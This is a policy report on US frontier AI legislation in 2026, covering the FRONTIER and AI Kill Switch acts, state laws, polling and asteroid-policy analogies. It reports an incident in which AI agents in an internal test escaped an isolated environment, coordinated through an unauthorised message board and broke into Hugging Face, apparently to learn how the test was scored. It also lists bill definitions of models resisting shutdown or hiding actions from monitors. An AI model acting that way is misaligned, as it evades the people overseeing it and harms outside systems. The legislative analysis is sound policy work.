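The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the most developed proposal in Congress. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that they divided the draft because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. The safety rules became a separate bill, which went mainly to the Energy and Commerce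 Committee.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, the date given in both the list of House actions in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) and the sponsor's own announcement, the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Two other sources differ. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) gives June, when the earlier draft came out, and the advocacy group ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) implies 21 July.

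The bill started with three sponsors from each party, and by mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors. Its requirements increase with a company's size. The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
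| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register, and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years | Also hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

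The framework is a company's written plan for managing catastrophic risks. The bill defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

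The bill's threshold of fifty casualties is far lower than the tenth of humanity that the National Research Council used for a global asteroid catastrophe. The definition also doesn't require the danger to be improbable. Congress could therefore pass the bill without deciding whether the superforecasters or Dario Amodei are more accurate about the odds of an AI disaster.

The verifiers would have to judge whether a company's precautions are good enough that the expected benefits of its models outweigh the catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. This resembles the expected-loss calculation for asteroids, but for AI there is no agreed estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. A verifier who accepted the superforecasters' figure could approve a model that a verifier who accepted Amodei's would reject.

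#### Audits and incident reports

The yearly audit is narrower than the verifier's assessment. An auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, however weak, while the verifier judges whether the framework and the company's other precautions are adequate. Both would have access to staff and unredacted records, and the verifier's work would cover models that a company uses internally but has not released.

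The Commerce Department would license the verifiers, which the bill calls independent verification organisations, and could revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved proved inadequately protected. FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* favours this arrangement because it uses specialists from outside government and leaves the department to set standards and step in when a catastrophe looks imminent. But each company would choose its own verifier. Commerce would write rules against conflicts of interest, and GAO would report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the industry.

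A developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had occurred. Such incidents include loss of control of a model, theft of its weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine what the model does), and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. If an incident put anyone at imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

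The reports would go to the Commerce Department in confidence, and state attorneys general could ask to receive them. Congress would get only anonymised, combined information once a year, starting by January 2028. Breaking these rules could cost a company up to $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general who had opted in could sue to collect the penalty.

#### The emergency order

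The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes two stages. A provisional order would need only a preliminary finding and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

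A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary. If the Secretary then issued an order, the company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify it. The company could then go to federal court in Washington. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

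The emergency power would also prevent any other federal official from restricting a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw public access to two of its models, then lifted the controls at the end of the month (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Members of both parties asked what legal basis the administration had. Under the FRONTIER Act, it might have had to use the emergency procedure instead, depending on the reason it gave.

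#### Weak points in the text

The bill would let Commerce raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. Raising them makes sense if ordinary models pass 10²⁶ operations without becoming dangerous. But if better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the new office might also be too weak for its job. Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint an Under Secretary for AI Security, who must write the rules, license verifiers and review every incident report from a developer. Large developers would pay fees to cover the registry's costs, but the sponsors' summary mentions no money for the office's other work. The asteroid programme had a similar problem. It received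 an ambitious mandate in 2005, and twenty years later it had one full-time civil servant to oversee it.

If the bill became law this month, Commerce would have 180 days to write the main rules, and large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and begin annual audits. The deadline for very large developers would come a year after Commerce licensed the first available verifier, probably in mid-2028 at the earliest.

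#### The November rewrite

The bill's effect on state law has been the most disputed issue. In *Congress Should Do Something*, the legal scholar Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law. The narrower July version would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. ARI preferred it to the June draft but still wanted important changes.

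On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline under which federal law would override weaker state laws but not stricter ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to develop more AI largely without people).

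Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. She had published no revised text by late November, so H.R. 9925 as introduced in July was still the only version before the House. If she goes ahead without Obernolte and no other Republican sponsors the new version, it will not count as cross-party under this report's definition.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) is shorter and deals mainly with what happens after something has gone wrong. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Moran had introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act in late June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

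The bill applies only if the computing power used to develop a system would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It also applies only if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions annually and so could widen the law's reach, which Commerce could not do under the FRONTIER Act.

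Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down completely. Homeland Security would have 90 days to write the rules. It would also have to consider less drastic measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability or switching to an earlier version, because a sudden shutdown could disrupt hospitals or power grids that depend on the system.

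The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), lists four kinds of incident that would let the department issue an order:

- a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator didn't intend and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
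- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second requires harm. The definition of loss of control is also broad, since much ordinary software misbehaviour could be described as pursuing an unintended goal. The bill protects against overuse mainly by requiring the response to be proportionate to the incident.

A company would have 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act. It could ask the department to reconsider an order within 48 hours, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also take the order to the federal appeals court in Washington. Penalties would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions,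 twice the maximum for each violation of a FRONTIER order.

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not have covered that breach. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and the breach began during an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model.

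Lieu could answer that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, and that a test is no longer controlled once it reaches another company's systems. But the bill would still not cover the unreleased model, because it applies to systems that companies offer to outsiders. The FRONTIER Act fits the case better because it explicitly covers internal use and treats loss of control as a reportable incident, even during a test.

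### Proposals for a ban, and for liability

In September Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in both chambers. It would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is in place to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring, the abilities that define superintelligence in the bill include speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without permission and continuing to operate when a human tries to shut it down.

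The ban's reach would depend heavily on how a regulator combined these criteria. The model that broke into Hugging Face might already count as superintelligent if getting into secured systems were enough by itself. If a system had to show every ability, the ban might not apply until it was too late to enforce. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, also plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties for some company employees.

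Other members would rather let victims sue. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act that would make those who build or operate AI agents liable for hacking. Trahan has a similar proposal in the House, the CLAIM Act. A September Senate draft would impose a duty of care on developers, which in general law means an obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm. A duty of care is easy to write into law because Congress doesn't have to specify the precautions. But courts usually decide what was reasonable only after someone has been hurt, so this approach is poorly suited to a disaster that could kill the people who would sue.

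The industry has also proposed legislation. Amodei called for mandatory testing by outside bodies in a June blog post, and Anthropic published a draft bill in October. Neither Anthropic's bill nor the Senate draft has legal force, and Congress can't vote on either until a member introduces it.

### The White House accord

The administration has preferred voluntary agreements with companies. In early June Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit their most advanced models for government review up to 30 days before giving them to "trusted partners". Under the order, security agencies and the Treasury were to develop classified tests, but companies could refuse to take part.

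On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

The accord is not law, because Congress didn't vote on it and it creates no legal duties or penalties. If a signatory dismissed its auditor, it would break a promise to the president but not a statute. The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes sue a company for misleading consumers about its practices, so a public promise can have legal consequences, but such a suit is a much weaker tool than a fine for missing an audit. A later president could also ignore the accord without asking Congress to repeal anything.

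A voluntary promise may change what companies do. NASA adopted its 1998 goal of finding large asteroids without a statute and largely met it. But NASA is a public agency that depends on Congress for its money, and it had no competitors that could gain by skipping the search. AI companies have stronger reasons to abandon a costly promise if their rivals do.

### State laws as a test of cross-party support

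California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would override parts of SB 53, though it borrows much of the law's language, including definitions with thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage.

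New York's RAISE Act has a similar purpose and a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. According to Trahan's office, the July version of the FRONTIER Act was meant to displace all three laws.

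Democrats control the legislature and governor's office in each of these states, so none of the three laws needed Republican votes. But when the New York Senate passed an early version of RAISE in June 2025, the vote was 58 to 1. Democrats held 41 of the 63 seats, so at least 17 of the 22 Republicans voted for it. This shows that many Republican legislators had no strong objection to the idea, but not that they would have put any effort into it themselves.

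Utah is a harder test because Republicans control the state and one of them, Doug Fiefia, wrote its bill, HB 286. The bill covered developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and placed the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, much as in California, and employees punished for speaking up would have gained the right to sue. The bill also required plans to protect children who use popular chatbots.

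Utah's HB 286 passed a state House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) concludes that the administration helped stop it. The timing makes that likely, although state senators may have had their own objections.

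Fiefia, who sponsored the bill, beat a sitting senator in a Republican primary in June by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent. Many things affect a primary, so the result is weak evidence that Utah Republicans wanted the bill, but it is good evidence that sponsoring one needn't end a career. On 1 December, Fiefia told a Washington panel that he would try again in the coming session (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

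Utah's experience suggests that Republican state legislators will support frontier AI rules when nobody powerful in their party objects, but that an objection from their own president can be enough to stop them. Such an objection is a bigger obstacle to a federal bill, because a president can veto it.

### The lame-duck session

By 2 December 2026 Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law. In September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and said its companion bills could be combined with it for a full House vote in December. By late November his Democratic partner was rewriting the safety bill without him.

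The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants it passed before the session ends, but his party doesn't take control of the House until January. The party has just elected him to its fourth-ranking post in the chamber. He and Obernolte also have the American Leadership in AI Act, which combines more than 20 earlier AI proposals, and a separate bill to protect AI whistleblowers. No committee had yet taken up either bill for amendment and a vote.

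Congress has had more success adding AI provisions to defence bills. The defence authorization for fiscal 2026, which it passed in December 2025, included rules on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. Those rules are law, but they apply to the government's own use of AI and put no general safety duties on the companies that build frontier models.

The House version of the defense policy bill for fiscal 2027 would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House passed it on 22 July, probably by 216 votes to 212. MeriTalk gives the vote as 219 to 206, but *US House passes defense authorization bill* (Gungor and Guldogan, 2026) lists 209 Republicans, six Democrats and one independent in favour, which adds up to 216.

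Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate's version a week earlier in a dispute over military action involving Iran and the size of the budget, not AI. According to the Congressional Record, Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had submitted an amendment on cooperation against AI security risks, but that didn't guarantee a vote. In late November negotiators were still discussing the final defence bill, and the AI measures with the most momentum concerned chip exports.

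On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25, with support from both parties, to advance an AI-related bill on energy permits that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. The bill still needed amendments and a final vote, and it contains no known safety rules for AI models. The FRONTIER and Kill Switch acts will expire on 3 January unless Congress passes them by then.

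## Public alarm, and when it helps

Several asteroid mandates came soon after a near miss or an impact, which suggests that Congress acts on a rare danger when an event alarms the public. A rival theory is that the parties agree more easily when an issue gets little public attention. Which theory is right matters for frontier AI because it drew heavy attention from voters and legislators in 2026.

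### Attention, concern and focusing events

Salience is how much attention the public and legislators give an issue at a given time. It differs from probability, since a meteor explosion can put asteroids on front pages without changing the odds of the next impact. It also differs from concern, which is what people express when a pollster raises a subject. Someone can fear nuclear war for decades without ever mentioning it to a member of Congress. Pollsters usually measure salience by asking people to name the country's most important problem, without suggesting answers.

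A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a danger and creates a chance to legislate. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article, adds that such events are rare and harmful, and that they can reveal worse harm to come. For the largest catastrophes, the focusing event has to be a near miss or a smaller version of the disaster, because the full disaster might leave no legislature to respond.

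*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, gives the standard account of how events lead to laws. It describes three "streams" that run largely independently. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) defines them as problem recognition, proposal development by experts, and politics, which includes elections, lobbying and the public mood. A law becomes likely when the three meet in a short "policy window", which a disaster or an election can open. Advocates need a proposal ready beforehand, because the window may close before they can write one.

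Kingdon's account is easy to apply after the fact, since almost any successful law had a problem, a proposal and a political opening behind it. It is more useful for predicting failures. If no proposal is ready, or the politics are hostile, even a very alarming event should produce no law.

Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and finds that the effect of a disaster depended heavily on who was organised to use it. Scientists and engineers used earthquakes to argue for preparation. No comparable group did this with hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock and led to the Oil Pollution Act a year later. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 led to much less legislation, partly because supporters and opponents of nuclear power were both well organised and disagreed about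 what the accident meant. In a later paper, Birkland says that focusing events give advocates more effective arguments for the changes they want.

Attention also fades. *Up and down with ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". At first, experts worry about a problem that the public ignores. Then a dramatic event alarms people, and they believe society can fix the problem quickly. Next they learn what a solution would cost. They get discouraged or bored, and for a long time afterwards the issue regains their attention only occasionally. But the programmes that Congress set up during the alarm usually survive.

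Downs expected this cycle for problems that most people don't suffer from, that are no longer exciting, and that arise from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority. Nobody profits from asteroids, so learning the cost of a search shouldn't turn many people against it. But AI benefits powerful companies and many ordinary users, so Downs's theory predicts that support for limits on AI will weaken once people see what they would have to give up.

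Downs relied on his own impressions. Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested his idea in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, using 2,071 changes to federal organisations between 1933 and 1982, such as the creation or abolition of an agency. Activity in almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, during or just after the height of public concern. In five areas with peaks in the 1940s or 1960s, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak than before it. That figure may be inflated, because their "1930s" covers less than seven years and their "1970s" more than twelve. An agency or programme can also survive without enough money to do its job, as NASA's asteroid search did for years. Still, the study suggests that brief public alarm can leave a lasting institution if Congress acts in time.

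### What the asteroid scares produced

The most alarming asteroid events did not produce the strongest laws, though they should have if alarm produces law. The table compares the harm from five events in The Planetary Society's timeline with what Congress did after each.

| Event | Harm on Earth | What followed in Congress | New statute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asclepius passes close, 1989 | None | Order for a study, 1990 | Yes |
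| Astronomers rediscover comet Swift–Tuttle, 1992 | None | No mandate | No |
| Shoemaker-Levy 9 hits Jupiter, 1994 | None | House request for a survey | No |
| Astronomers discover Apophis, 2004 | None | Survey Act, 2005 | Yes |
| Meteor explodes over Chelyabinsk, 2013 | About 1,500 people injured | House bill repeating the 2005 goal | No |

Both statutes followed asteroids that missed Earth. One of them, Asclepius, can't have caused much public panic, since astronomers found it only after it had passed. Its main effect was probably on scientists and a few members of Congress, so legislators' attention to the risk may matter more here than voters' attention.

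Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 is a better example of alarm being useful. Its fragments hit Jupiter in July 1994 and left dark marks, some as large as the Earth, that amateur astronomers could see through small telescopes. The collision showed that large impacts still happen, but the House's request never became law.

Chelyabinsk was the only one of the five events to hurt anyone. On 15 February 2013 an object about 20 metres wide exploded in the air near the Russian city, and the shock wave damaged more than 7,000 buildings. Broken glass caused most injuries. In fairness to the alarm theory, Congress had already set the 140-metre goal, so it had less left to order. A 20-metre object is also far too small to fall under that goal, and a completed survey might well have missed it.

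The Chelyabinsk meteor probably didn't cause the doubling of NASA's asteroid budget, which The Planetary Society's timeline puts at $20 million in 2013 and $40 million in 2014. Fiscal 2014 began in October 2013, but agencies had started work on their requests well over a year earlier. Dreier reports that the White House had already settled the asteroid figure when the meteor exploded in February. It didn't publish the budget until April, so a late change was possible in principle. But NASA already had another reason to ask for more money, which was its plan to bring a small asteroid within reach of astronauts.

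There is no sign that the meteor made Congress want to spend more on the asteroid programme than the White House did. Congress passed the spending bills for fiscal 2014, 2015 and 2016 after the meteor, and in Dreier's table the programme received exactly what the White House requested in all three years. Congress did not exceed a request until fiscal 2017, when the extra money was for the DART spacecraft. Dreier thinks the meteor "certainly didn't hurt", and it may have protected the White House's larger request from cuts.

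### The case for quiet

The asteroid laws passed with little public attention, which may have helped them. In a 2021 essay on what they called the "Secret Congress", Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias argued that Congress still passes substantial cross-party laws, mostly on subjects that get little news coverage. When an issue becomes prominent, the president and party leaders take positions on it. Members of the other party then have a reason to oppose even a bill they like, because its passage would count as a victory for the president. The political scientist Frances Lee had found that Senate votes divide more sharply by party on issues on the president's agenda.

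The Survey Act fits this argument well because it was a short passage in a long NASA bill, and neither party had much to gain by fighting over it. Utah's AI bill also fits, since it passed a committee without dissent and died after the White House publicly opposed it.

*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, describes a drawback of low public attention. Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. He concluded that organised business usually gets its way when voters pay little attention to an issue, because managers know the subject, legislators defer to them and voters don't punish anyone for the result. When voters start paying attention, politicians have a reason to oppose business.

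This hardly mattered for asteroids, because no industry lost money when NASA searched for them. For AI, the two arguments together suggest that a low-profile bill would pass more easily but would probably require little of the companies. A strong bill may need public attention to overcome the companies' resistance, even though that attention makes it harder to keep the support of both parties.

Quiet bills may also pass for a simpler reason. Reporters tend to ignore bills that nobody is fighting over, so an uncontroversial bill would get little coverage and pass easily even if publicity did no harm.

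Researchers could tell the theories apart by following a bill that existed before a jump in attention. If alarm helps, members of both parties should sign on to the bill after the jump, and it should advance with its main provisions intact. If quiet helps, the bill's supporters should start to divide by party, and Congress should pass mainly the provisions that few people noticed, probably as part of a larger bill. Researchers would also need to measure attention separately, for example by counting news stories, because otherwise they could find an alarming event to explain almost any law.

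The FRONTIER Act comes close to testing the alarm theory against the quiet theory. Its sponsors published a draft in June 2026, before the year's best-known AI incident, and the bill had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, as the alarm theory predicts. But by late November its Democratic sponsor was rewriting it without her Republican partner, while the less contentious bills from the same package had cleared a committee in July, as the quiet theory would predict. This is weak evidence for either theory, because the sponsors disagreed mainly about state law, which had divided Congress long before the incident. The election had also given Democrats a reason to wait until January, when they would have more votes.

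### The AI incidents of 2026

The incident happened in July, during one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. AI agents, which are models that can carry out computer tasks by themselves, got out of an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), more than 1,200 agents had been communicating through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

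The break-in was an unusual focusing event because it did little visible damage. It killed nobody, and OpenAI found no evidence of broader harm on the four other services where the agents also got into accounts. It alarmed people because of what more capable agents might do. Legislators also depended on OpenAI for much of the evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from another organisation had only six days at the company to investigate. Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican, complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. By contrast, much of the evidence about the Chelyabinsk meteor was public from the start because drivers had filmed it.

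Members introduced the FRONTIER and AI Kill Switch acts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The break-in can't have inspired the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the June draft, and two days would have been very little time to write the AI Kill Switch Act from scratch. This fits Kingdon's account well, since proposals already existed when the problem became visible.

Congress was busier in September, partly because of a resignation. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving because he thought AI companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Two days later Semafor reported that Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was negotiating a safety bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and John Thune. Its sources said that Coxon's resignation had largely prompted the bill, according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks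 fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Coxon's warning had apparently moved these senators more than the break-in had, though they might have reacted less to it without the break-in.

Other members acted the same week. Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked the company to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models, and Bernie Sanders announced his bill to ban superintelligence. AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these moves but notes that even narrow attempts to regulate technology companies have failed over the years.

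Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) dismisses Hawley's investigation as a mild concession to public opposition, and points out that most AI bills have never reached a committee vote. The magazine isn't neutral, since its parent company is suing OpenAI, but it is right that letters and investigations are much easier to produce than laws. House members had already asked OpenAI to provide its internal incident logs by 24 August, and received only some of them, a week late.

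On 16 September, 20 organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), wrote to Senate leaders to demand binding federal standards, citing the summer's incidents. In Birkland's terms, AI has an organised group ready to use an alarming event. It also has an organised industry, which makes it more like nuclear power than earthquakes. However, some companies, including OpenAI, were also asking for mandatory rules.

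On the same day, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to legislate before the midterms had almost gone. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent for a bill requiring companies to keep a kill switch under their own control. Any one senator could block that request. He thought a broader AI bill could not pass before the election, and probably not in the lame-duck session either.

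That was eight weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. An approaching election had left less time to act, so this wasn't quite the fading of interest that Downs described. In December, AP was still reporting new drafts and growing pressure. A group called Irreplaceable had just launched a $1 million-plus campaign to halt frontier AI development, modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement. AP also reported more urgency in Congress after two hearings that week with Nvidia's chief executive, but those dealt with the risk of powerful chips reaching China, which is a different danger from losing control of a model.

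### What voters are worried about

In a September 2026 AP-NORC Center poll, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent said "about right" and 8 percent said "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

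The summer's incidents probably don't explain those figures. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 percent of adults already said AI was advancing "too quickly" in February, five months before the break-in. Excluding the 16 percent who chose "not sure", the share was 75 percent, higher than in September. The polls worded the question differently, so concern may not have fallen, but they show no sign that the incidents increased it.

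Concern was already high in July 2023, when YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that 72 percent preferred to slow AI down and 86 percent believed it could accidentally cause a catastrophic event. People may agree that something could happen without expecting it. Even so, Congress has had evidence of broad concern for three years and has passed no law on the safety of frontier models.

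People who want caution don't agree on who should impose it. In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, 8 in 10 favoured careful development of AI over rapid advancement. But only 24 percent wanted Congress to oversee it, slightly fewer than chose the states or the industry. A member of Congress could reasonably read those numbers as support for caution but not as a clear demand for a federal law.

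Fear of catastrophe is one of several worries about AI, and polls sometimes combine them. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults. Most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and even more worry about people using AI to harm others. Very few want to stop AI completely, partly because most think the country needs it to compete.

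Jobs are a separate and older worry. In May CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults whether AI would "increase, decrease, or not have any impact on" the number of jobs, and 65 percent expected a decrease. When a Reuters/Ipsos poll asked 4,446 adults about several dangers separately in August 2025, 77 percent worried that people would use AI to stir up political chaos, 71 percent that it would put too many people out of work permanently, and 61 percent about its electricity use, according to Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025).

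Protecting children is another separate cause. A cross-party bill on children's internet safety has repeatedly stalled, so even a danger that parents readily understand doesn't guarantee a law. According to AP, the White House used its March legislative framework to ask Congress to protect children and keep electricity prices from surging, among other things. None of the aims AP lists concerns an AI catastrophe. Congress could therefore pass a popular "AI law" that doesn't regulate frontier models.

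The midterm exit polls show how easily these worries get mixed up. In an NBC News exit poll, 23 percent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor, a total of 56 percent (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also gives a figure of over half, but for "AI data centers". A voter who disliked noisy buildings and a voter who feared losing control of AI could have given the same answer. The economy and fuel prices still ranked higher than data centres among voters' concerns.

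A survey of 1,000 adults in August helps to separate the motives for opposing data centres. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 65 percent opposed them in their communities. Asked to explain why in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent the cost of utilities. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry.

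Some of the opposition may still be about AI itself. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent people's fear of losing their jobs to AI, as well as rising energy prices. CBS also found that voters who think AI does more harm than good oppose having a data centre nearby. A data centre is one of the few parts of the AI industry that a town can see and vote against, so people may direct wider worries at it. But none of the worries Steinhauser listed was about a catastrophe.

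AI was therefore a prominent issue at the end of 2026, with voters focused mostly on data centres, living costs and jobs. Most people also say in polls that they worry about AI causing serious harm on its own, but none of these polls shows that this worry decided many votes. Among legislators, the danger of losing control of AI became a prominent issue in its own right after July and prompted investigations and new bills.

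## A remedy that a law can name

Several members of Congress had AI bills ready, or nearly ready, when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but it is less clear whether any of those bills contained a remedy that would work.

A remedy is a defined fix if it passes three tests:

- experts agree that it would work;
- a statute can state it as a task with an end point, so that outsiders can tell whether anyone has finished it;
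- a named body, usually an agency, can carry it out.

People can agree on a goal without defining a remedy. Most Americans want the government to keep AI under human control, but that goal doesn't specify what engineers should build or what inspectors should check. A duty to study a danger doesn't define a remedy either, because an agency can deliver its report on time without reducing the danger. Such duties pass easily because they cost little and don't require anyone to change anything. They can still matter if a study produces something that a later law can order. The 140-metre asteroid goal, for example, came from a 2003 NASA study, two years before Congress adopted it.

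### Asteroids: finding them was enough to start

The 2005 survey goal passes all three tests. Astronomers agreed that telescopes could find asteroids and that repeated sightings would reveal their orbits. The goal had a measurable end point, 90 percent, and NASA was the obvious body to reach it. NASA still missed the deadline, so a defined remedy doesn't guarantee results.

But finding an asteroid doesn't stop it, and in 2005 nobody had ever deliberately changed the course of one. Twelve years later, NASA was planning two deflection tests but didn't have the money to fly either, according to Physics Today's *Effort in asteroid defense under way despite funding constraints* (2017). One was DART, which NASA then expected to cost about $250 million. It eventually cost about $325 million.

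On 26 September 2022 DART hit Dimorphos head-on at about 6 kilometres a second. Dimorphos is a moonlet, roughly 160 metres wide, that circles a larger asteroid called Didymos. NASA chose a pair of asteroids because a push from one small spacecraft barely alters an asteroid's path around the Sun but noticeably changes the time a moonlet takes to circle its companion. Telescopes on Earth can measure that time from the slight dips in brightness when one body shadows the other.

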